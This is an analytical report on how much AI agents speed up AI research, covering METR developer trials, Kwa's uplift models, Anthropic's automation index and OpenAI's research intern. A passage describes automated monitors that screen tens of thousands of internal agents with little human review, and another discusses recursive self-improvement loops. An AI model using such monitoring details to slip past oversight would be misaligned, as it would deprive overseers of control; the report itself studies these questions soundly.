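How much we can infer from a developer's refusal to join the trial depends on the pay. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand and one hour with AI, and the developer would do it anyway. Outside the trial, they would work one hour. If they join, they have an equal chance of working one hour or three, so they work two hours on average. At $50 an hour they earn $100, all for one extra hour of work. A developer who values an hour at $100 should refuse only if they expect AI to make the task more than three times as fast. At METR's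 earlier rate of $150, the same developer would earn $300 for the extra hour and should always accept.

But in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial, which paid $150 an hour, describes leaving out tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. AI slowed the developers in that trial down on average. People may therefore refuse to work without AI because they expect it to save time, whether or not it does, or because working with it is less tiring. Anthropic's staff said that 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves.

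Reluctance to give up AI tools seems to have grown. Rethink Priorities (2025) surveyed 1,963 people between January and March 2025. Half of the technology workers used language models for two hours a week or less, and respondents expected only a modest loss of productivity if they could no longer use them. A year later, the median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. The groups and questions differ, but the change is in the direction one would expect from better tools and heavier use.

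METR considers the 29% weak evidence of productivity. It had Claude estimate most people's salaries from their employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their estimated pay. A more basic problem is that an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer. A worker could reasonably pay nothing for AI that doubles their output, or pay a lot to avoid tedious work. METR suggests asking employers how much money they would accept to go without the tools, and taking the tools away from some people for a month so that the answers have consequences.

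Using AI may also make people less able to work without it. Some of Anthropic's staff worried that they were losing skills they no longer practised, and a few solved problems by hand to stay sharp. If a task used to take an engineer three hours by hand and now takes four because they are out of practice, the apparent speedup from a tool that does it in one hour rises from threefold to fourfold, even though the tool hasn't improved. For an employer, the lost skill matters more than the inflated figure, because the engineer needs the same skill to notice when an agent's code is wrong.

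## From more code to faster research

Anthropic's June essay reported an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, a measure that doesn't depend on engineers' opinions of their own productivity. The body of the essay compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, but its opening uses 2021 to 2025. The two baselines can't both give exactly eight, because output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, which makes the 2021 to 2025 average higher than the 2024 level. The 2024 baseline is cleaner because it predates coding agents.

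Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The essay also notes that programmers made about a billion commits on GitHub in 2025 and were on course for 14 billion in 2026, though the amount of useful software is presumably not growing as fast.

Anthropic doesn't try to convert its eightfold figure into a research gain. That would require estimating how much more a researcher achieves with eight times the code, and then how much faster a lab's research progresses when its researchers achieve more.

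### A model of one researcher

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total effective output. An uplift of 2 is equivalent to researchers doing everything twice as fast, including thinking and writing. This differs from having twice as many researchers, who would partly duplicate each other's work. Kwa presents the estimate as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

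His simplest model is

*Y* = *C*^*b* × *W*^(1 − *b*)

where *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *W* is the amount of other work, and *b* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Both *C* and *W* start at 1. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Kwa sets *b* at 0.5 and assumes that AI doesn't help with other work at all, so *W* stays at 1. If *C* rises to 8, output rises to 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

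The exponent of 0.5 builds in diminishing returns, since each doubling of code raises output by only 41%. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. The choice has a large effect on the uplift, which would be 1.87 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding and 4.29 if they spent 70%. With eight times as much code, the uplift exceeds 2 only if coding used to take more than a third of a researcher's time.

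An uplift of 2.83 is above the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets for someone who spends half the week coding. That limit applies only to a fixed set of tasks, and in Kwa's model researchers switch to experiments that need more code for the same amount of thinking. The extra code has some value, and the estimate depends on whether it is as valuable as the formula assumes.

### Why substitution hardly matters at eight

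The Cobb-Douglas formula also fixes how easily code can substitute for other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 in Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0, more code is useless without more of the other work, and vice versa, while at very high values the two are nearly interchangeable. Kwa tested other values with a more general formula, assuming that researchers divide their time as productively as they can.

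For each σ, he calculated how much AI must have sped up each hour of coding to produce eight times as much code. Here are his results applied to a 40-hour week that used to include 20 hours of coding.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Hours coding now | Hours on other work now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 1.4 | 38.6 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 6.9 | 33.1 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 2.83 |
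| 2 | 4.8 | 33.1 | 6.9 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 38 | 2 | 3.07 |

If code and other work need each other, researchers shift time to the other work when coding gets faster. They can then merge eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster, and the time this frees raises their output. If code can replace other work, researchers spend nearly all week coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same amount of code. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, a chart of the model, describes these as opposing effects that largely cancel.

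They cancel this closely only because the figure is eight. The leading term in the effect of σ vanishes when code output has grown by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, and grows quickly above that. Anthropic's October listing documents report a 45-fold rise. If they count code the same way as the June essay, Cobb-Douglas gives an uplift of 6.7, but the general formula gives 3.7 at σ = 0.5 and 12.2 at σ = 2. The newer figure, though larger, is therefore much weaker evidence about researchers than the eightfold one.

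The eightfold figure also constrains σ. If each experiment needed a fixed amount of other work, faster coding could at most double the number of experiments, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa thinks it reasonable that AI speeds up coding less than 23-fold and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which implies that σ is at least 0.5.

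That inference assumes that people write code only when it's worth their time. Someone who thinks code depends heavily on other work to be useful could accept the same figures and conclude that much of the new code is useless. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing what share of their time its researchers now spend coding.

### Code that is longer or worth less

A plotting script is low-stakes, but an error in the code that trains an AI model can waste a lot of compute. AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code more, so Kwa built a version of the model that separates the two kinds. It assumes that when AI makes low-stakes code eight times faster to write, it makes high-stakes code only twice as fast to write, and that the two kinds are poor substitutes for each other.

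Suppose researchers used to split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. To produce eight times as much code in total, AI would have to speed up low-stakes code about 23-fold and high-stakes code 2.8-fold. Researchers would then produce nearly 12 times as much low-stakes code and about four times as much high-stakes code. Because research needs both, this output would be worth only 6.2 times the old amount, and the uplift would be 2.49. Across the starting shares Kwa considers plausible, the uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

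AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers worked on issues both with and without AI, and Kwa calculates that they added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. His "sketchy central estimate" is 1.83. At that ratio, eight times as many lines would be equivalent to about 4.4 times as many written without AI, which gives an uplift of 2.09 in the simple model and 1.84 to 2.08 in the version with two kinds of code.

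Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per contributor was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, and newer models don't seem much wordier, so most of the later rise must have another cause. Even if all of the rise by the end of 2025 was padding, the remaining 3.2-fold increase would give an uplift of 1.79. But Kwa concedes that researchers with very fast agents may stop reading the code, which could then become more bloated.

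Some code works and is no longer than necessary, but still hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. These resemble the "Cadillac tasks" that inflate estimates of time saved. Kwa argues that they can't be worthless if people choose their tasks sensibly. A job that AI makes 25 times faster should still have at least 4% of the value suggested by the time it would take without AI.

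METR's first trial suggests that people may not choose sensibly, though. Coding with agents can also be more fun than the rest of research. Kwa expects this problem to get worse as uplift grows, because a fast tool lets people waste effort on a larger scale.

He considers two other explanations for the eightfold figure less likely. One is that AI enormously speeds up writing a small amount of trivial code and hardly helps with anything else, which is hard to reconcile with how little code people now write by hand. The other is that the mix of contributors has changed. Anthropic divides by the number of people who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so salespeople who started coding would pull the average down, and occasional contributors who stopped would push it up.

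Kwa concludes that researcher uplift at Anthropic from coding agents is probably over 2, with about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. It could be higher, because he assumed that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model would give 3.22, which is closer to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in their March poll.

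His METR colleague Nate Rush puts more weight on the objections. If AI code is 1.5 times wordier, and about half of what remains after adjusting for that has very little value, Anthropic's contributors write about 2.5 times as much useful code, and the uplift is about 1.6. Rush also objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric. Neither of them has data on what Anthropic's extra code does, so their disagreement rests on guesses about its value. Studies of other programmers have measured some of what their extra code led to.

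### What the extra code became elsewhere

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's internal records to identify when each developer first adopted each AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The earlier year makes a safer comparison because a developer from the same year who hadn't visibly adopted a tool might have been using one privately.

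Commits rose by a cumulative 180% among developers who used code completion, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own. The gain was much larger for lines of code and much smaller for finished software.

| Stage of the work | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
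| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Kwa's simple formula would predict 4.2 times the output from 17.3 times the lines of code if coding took half these developers' time, but they released only 1.3 times as many versions of their software. Counting releases may understate their output somewhat, because a release can contain more than it used to, and Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only indirectly. Their check on app stores doesn't suggest that the extra software was valuable. New apps became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months didn't rise in any of the four stores they examined.

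Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of production, in which people have to review, combine and release what AI writes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next at 0.25, well below the 0.5 that Kwa treats as a minimum. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since Kwa's is the elasticity between code and all other research work. But if the elasticity in his model were 0.25, coding would have to be about 270 times faster to explain Anthropic's eightfold figure, and a researcher would spend around 35 minutes a week on coding. Either Anthropic's researchers find uses for extra code that open-source developers don't, or a good deal of Anthropic's new code has little value.

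One reason to expect a difference is that a researcher may use a script once to answer a question, without anyone having to release it. Demirer and colleagues also rely mostly on public projects and leave out software that companies write for internal use, which includes most of what a lab's researchers write. In addition, the developers chose when to adopt the tools. Demirer and colleagues match them with similar developers and find no difference in trends before adoption, which reduces the risk of mistaking a busy period for an effect of the tools. But a developer who adopts an agent on the day an ambitious project begins would still inflate the results.

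*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. The company did not limit their use of the tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise would have happened without AI, so the study compares each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues in the same month. Its preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods give gains of only 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the study argues that these methods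 count some of AI's effect as a company-wide trend.

People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features increased slightly faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The study found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers' gains, but a larger gain in projects started since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%).

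By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, similar to the share of code Claude writes at Anthropic. Yet output per developer rose 1.5 to 2 times, not eight times. Lines changed per developer rose about 2.25 times, so the company's engineers were either using agents much less intensively than Anthropic's or merging less code that wasn't needed.

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. People still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but more of those reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat,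 which is some reassurance about quality, though it wouldn't reveal code that works but is hard to maintain.

AI replaced some human reviewing at that company even as it gave people more code to review. Public projects in AI research show a weaker version of this pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with one. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few people may account for it. Among developers who operate fleets of agents, the rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, and later dropped below 30%.

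All of these comparisons need to account for the number of people. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, merged pull requests in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, rose from 38 a month in 2023 to an average of 797 a month in 2025 and the first half of 2026. The total rose 21-fold, but the project also attracted about ten more contributors every month. It averaged 274 contributors in the later period, or roughly three pull requests each a month.

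### From one researcher to the whole lab

Research pace, the rate at which a lab's AI development as a whole advances, depends on computing power as well as on researchers. If every researcher achieves 2.83 times as much, the pace therefore rises by a smaller factor. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which research pace is roughly researcher uplift to the power of 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 raises the pace by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

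A lab needs an uplift of about 3.5 to double its research pace solely by using AI to help its staff. In the simple model, that requires about 12 times as much code of the same value, or about 23 times as many lines if AI's code is 1.83 times as long.

| Period and assumption | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift | Research pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, lines at face value | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.29 |
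| Early 2026, lines at face value | 5.8 | 2.41 | 1.62 |
| April–June 2026, lines at face value | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| April–June 2026, code 1.83 times wordier | 4.4 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| April–June 2026, Rush's guess | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| Needed to double the pace | 12.4 | 3.53 | 2 |

Anthropic said in the system card it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 that the acceleration was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace. It added that AI had sped up engineering more than research judgement. Kwa notes that Anthropic hasn't published the method behind this claim. He thinks it probably doesn't contradict his estimate, because Anthropic was describing the whole lab and he was describing one researcher.

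That explanation works, especially if the figures compared come from the same period. The card came out in April, so the figures for early 2026 are the fairest comparison. They imply a research pace of 1.62, or 1.37 if the code is 1.83 times wordier. The lower figure fits "well short" better. The statement doesn't show whether the lab has doubled its pace since then. Applying the same formulas to the 45-fold figure from the listing documents would give a factor of about 2.0 at σ = 0.5 and 2.8 under Cobb-Douglas, but at that scale the result depends heavily on σ and on how much of the code is useful.

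Greenblatt's exponent is uncertain too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when a company spends its budget efficiently, an input's effect on output matches its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the exponent on labour were a third instead of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 would multiply the pace by only 1.41, and doubling the pace would take an eightfold uplift. However, spending shares measure the value of having more people, and making the same people faster may be worth more.

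The formula implies that a lab seeking the fastest progress on a fixed budget should spend 55% on staff and 45% on computing, however large the researcher uplift is. Doubling researchers' productivity raises the value of another researcher and another chip by the same proportion. AI that helps researchers would therefore increase a lab's demand for them only by enlarging its budget, for example by attracting investors.

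This result again depends on Cobb-Douglas. If researchers and chips are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, faster researchers run out of chips, and the lab should shift spending from staff to computing. If they are easier to substitute, it should do the opposite. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a study that tried to measure how easily one can replace the other in AI research reached no conclusion.

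A lab's research can speed up a lot before AI's contribution alone doubles its pace. Kwa says that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies the pace of research by about 1.6 each year without any help from AI. If a lab had eight times the computing power in two years and its researcher uplift reached about 3.5, its research would be 5.1 times as fast, with AI's help to staff contributing a factor of 2 and the added computing power a factor of 2.5. A doubling from AI alone is therefore a late warning of rapid progress. It is also a poor measure of how much of the researchers' work AI does, since Kwa estimates that an uplift of 3.5 basically requires AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

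### Whether the gains feed on themselves

If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, even a modest speedup could grow. Cunningham and colleagues set out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Opus 4.7.

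Their calculation breaks the loop into three links. Past data suggest that increasing research effort by a given percentage raises algorithmic efficiency by about the same percentage, so a lab needs less computing to train an equally good model. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more computing does, so an efficiency gain of about 15% raises capability by one point. The remaining unknown is how much a one-point better model increases research effort. If the increase is 15% or more, each point of progress leads to at least one more, and progress accelerates by itself.

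No data measure the missing link directly. For a rough figure, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave researchers no uplift when Claude Code came out in February 2025 and that the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 was accurate. The index rose by 16 points between those dates, so the gain was about 9% per point, compounded. One point of progress would then lead to a little over half a point more, which would lead to about a third of a point, and so on until the effect faded.

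They call the fourfold gain "very likely to be an overestimate". Substituting Kwa's figures gives a weaker loop. His researcher uplift of 2.83 over 16 points works out to about 7% per point, and a research pace of 1.77 works out to less than 4%. The research pace is more appropriate because the loop depends on how much the whole lab's research effort grows.

Cunningham and colleagues believe the loop is getting stronger, which an average over 16 points can hide. Kwa's figures support this. More than half of the proportional rise in Anthropic's code per contributor came in the first half of 2026, so the latest models must have added more code per point than the early ones, unless most of what they added was padding. Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They assume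 the share is still small, but at that rate agents could soon compete with experiments for chips.

The loop could also stall after early gains. Suppose a training run spends half its computing on one process and half on another, and agents learn to improve only the first. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the run's total computing by 45%, and no improvement to it alone could cut the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts of progress because agents are likely to do best where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a program run faster. New model designs need expensive experiments to test, so agents may help less with those.

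Research may also need larger experiments as it advances, or data that labs can't easily produce. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a July note about it for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish whether AI could do research as well and as cheaply as people from whether labs would stop employing people. Even if AI matched its researchers, a lab could keep them because it was slow to change or because regulators required it. Full automation would not guarantee faster progress either, since the difficulty of making new discoveries may grow faster than agents' ability to make them.

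The labs could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances came from AI. They also suggest a cheap survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling either one helped little but doubling both helped a lot, progress would depend on increasing them together. A lab whose agents kept making its researchers faster would then have reason to spend more of its next budget on computing power.

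## How much work agents finish without a person

A lab that spends more of its budget on agents also has to pay people to direct and check them, and the number of people it needs depends on how much work an agent can do alone. Figures for code output and uplift don't measure this. In Kwa's simple model, if agents produce eight times as much code, the uplift is the same whether a researcher corrects the agent every ten minutes or once a week.

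### Degrees of delegation

Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and development, and rated from 0 to 5 how far it thinks current AI automates each one. Epoch calls this a first attempt, based on brainstorming and a review of earlier work. Since then, Anthropic has adopted the scale and OpenAI has adopted the list of tasks.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels of AI involvement. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds a problem, then devises, builds, tests and deploys a solution without a person. The sparse-attention project could fall at any of these levels.

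| Degree of delegation | Epoch's level | What happens in the sparse-attention project |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the work with AI's help | Below 3 | The researcher writes the new code and asks a chatbot about an error message |
| A person directs an agent | 3 | The researcher tells the agent which files to change, reads each version and chooses the next step |
| An agent leads under supervision | 4 | The researcher asks whether sparse attention would work in this model, then checks the agent's report |
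| An agent works alone | 5 | The agent notices that long texts waste computing power, tries sparse attention and adds it to the next model |

Levels 4 and 5 are far apart. If a researcher types one sentence, an agent does the job, and the researcher accepts the result unread, the work isn't level 5, because a person chose the problem, but it takes hardly any human labour. A lab with no level 5 work could therefore still have handed most of its staff's former tasks to agents.

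Running time is a poor measure of an agent's independence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on millions of interactions, found that Claude Code was working on its own for longer periods. But an agent that spends five hours on the wrong approach needs more human help than one that finishes in ten minutes.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype "R&D Automation Index". Anthropic gathered internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and had its own models rate the work on Epoch's scale.

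Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, where people closely direct AI, or level 4, where Claude leads, so level 3 made up at least 64%. Anthropic found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

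The rise is large, but the index may exaggerate the change in human effort because it sorts work into levels. Suppose the raters count a task as led by AI once a person does less than a third of it. If the person's share drops from 35% to 30% in 26 tasks out of 100, the index rises by 26 points, but the human work saved is 26 × 5%, or 1.3 tasks' worth. The true saving was probably bigger, since tasks that reach level 4 may go well past the threshold, but the index alone can't show by how much.

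The records also capture writing better than thinking. A researcher might settle the whole approach on a walk and then send Claude a one-line request, which would look like a high-level prompt. The opposite error can occur if an engineer reports fixing a bug that Claude fixed. Between February and August, staff may have moved more of their work into channels where agents leave a record, which could appear in the index as a change in who did the work. Outside engineers could test the ratings by scoring a sample of the same tasks by hand. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor measures like this one.

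Anthropic already relies heavily on AI to supervise its agents, and in security monitoring people read only a tiny fraction of what the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, several for every employee. An automated monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These systems check for threats, not the quality of research, so a researcher still has to judge whether an experiment makes sense.

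### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's index, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" by its target date of September. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would also work under human supervision, by March 2028.

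OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each of its researchers' requests and to judge whether agents succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

So even if agents had succeeded at every such task, they would have finished fewer than half without help, and at a 60% success rate, fewer than 30%. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and people may have had to sort those out too. The claim to have built an intern can still hold, because human interns also need correcting, but somebody has to manage the system. The intervention figure covers only tasks of a working day or less, while the definition of an intern extends to tasks of several days.

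Anthropic uses a stricter definition of success, counting a Claude Code session only if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Given a little text and access to the machines by an engineer, Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

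The 76% figure isn't enough to conclude that Claude needs less help than OpenAI's agents. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by how long they take, but an open-ended question can be quick to answer. An AI judge can also mistake silence for satisfaction, as METR's did.

OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human labour in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats this as a measure of how much work people hand over, rather than of how many researchers agents could replace. Use was very uneven, with the median researcher using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices and those in the top tenth each using over $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

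OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch's categories and found that every kind of research work had grown since January. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of runs then grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. That share may understate the agents' part in planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program, but it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

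Agents have most clearly taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give each other. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions and now spends the time improving other systems. Requests in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI doesn't think they moved to another channel run by people.

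Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He was comparing what each could do now. A lab that uses a model instead of an intern loses the chance to train and assess someone it might later hire.

### Tests with a fixed goal

Controlled tests remove some of the doubt about how much a person contributed. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic reports that this length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. A person still has to find out which attempts failed, which may be a lot of work on a 12-hour task.

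Anthropic gives every new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

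Anthropic warns against applying the figure of 52 to real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and engineers may have already removed most of the waste from a lab's main training code. The human benchmark of four comes from one working day, and a person with a month might do much better. The comparison between models is still sound, because the task stayed the same while the models improved. The task covers work in which the computer can check every attempt and nobody has to decide what counts as better.

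In April 2026, Anthropic gave its agents a more open problem. A weak AI model supervises the training of a stronger one, and the question is how much of the stronger model's ability survives the weak model's mistakes. The score is 0% if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 100% if it does as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. For example, if the weak model scores 60 on a test and a strong model trained on correct answers scores 80, a strong model that scores 70 after weak supervision gets 50%.

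Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared findings with each other, recovered 97%. In the example, the people would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power. Two people work about a tenth of those hours in a week, so the agents weren't necessarily more effective per hour. But a lab can buy 800 agent hours much more easily than it can find 20 researchers for a week.

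The method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents could use the score to tell which experiments were working. Anthropic says setting the direction was the only meaningful thing a person did. But finding a question with such a clear score can be most of the difficulty in a research scientist's work.

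### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when no such score exists. They used the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is working on data unlike its training data.

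For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, money for chips and web access to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed each paper. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Twelve of the project's collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept", and their median estimate was 30%.

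The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. In one run, the agent traced repeated crashes on four rented machines to a missing system directory and fixed the fault. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. People stepped in to patch a bug in the software running the agents, give them an extra day and ask for a more readable draft.

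The agents' judgement was much worse. Their first ideas resembled the researchers' ideas, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which Viet Nguyen, a co-author of the paper, called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

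Kirgis and colleagues also used AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped a lot with those of the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than rethinking the experiments. The AI reviews listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, so the agents gave both similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers could recognise good research, because the reviewers saw only bad papers.

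Two papers are a small sample, and their authors knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Neither problem is likely to have changed the verdict, because the scores were so low. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced similar results and nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

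The experiment is weaker evidence about agents working with a researcher, because no expert could step in when an agent went wrong. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. A researcher checking in then might have told them to run a bigger test, and an hour of such advice might have rescued six days of work. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest agents that do poor research on their own could still make an experienced supervisor much more productive.

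Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It picked 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave a model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

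If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview's suggestion would be the better one about 42% of the time. A researcher who could recognise those cases would do better than either the model or a researcher working alone, but this role is useful only as long as the researcher can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of a frontier lab's progress depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, since labs make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, agents could do much of the work that improves models before they can write a good conference paper.

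### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, partly tests that argument. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI.

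People still controlled the research, and the speedup came largely from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The November findings support that criticism, because progress nearly doubled in speed at a company where, by its own index, people were still closely directing or supervising nearly all the work.

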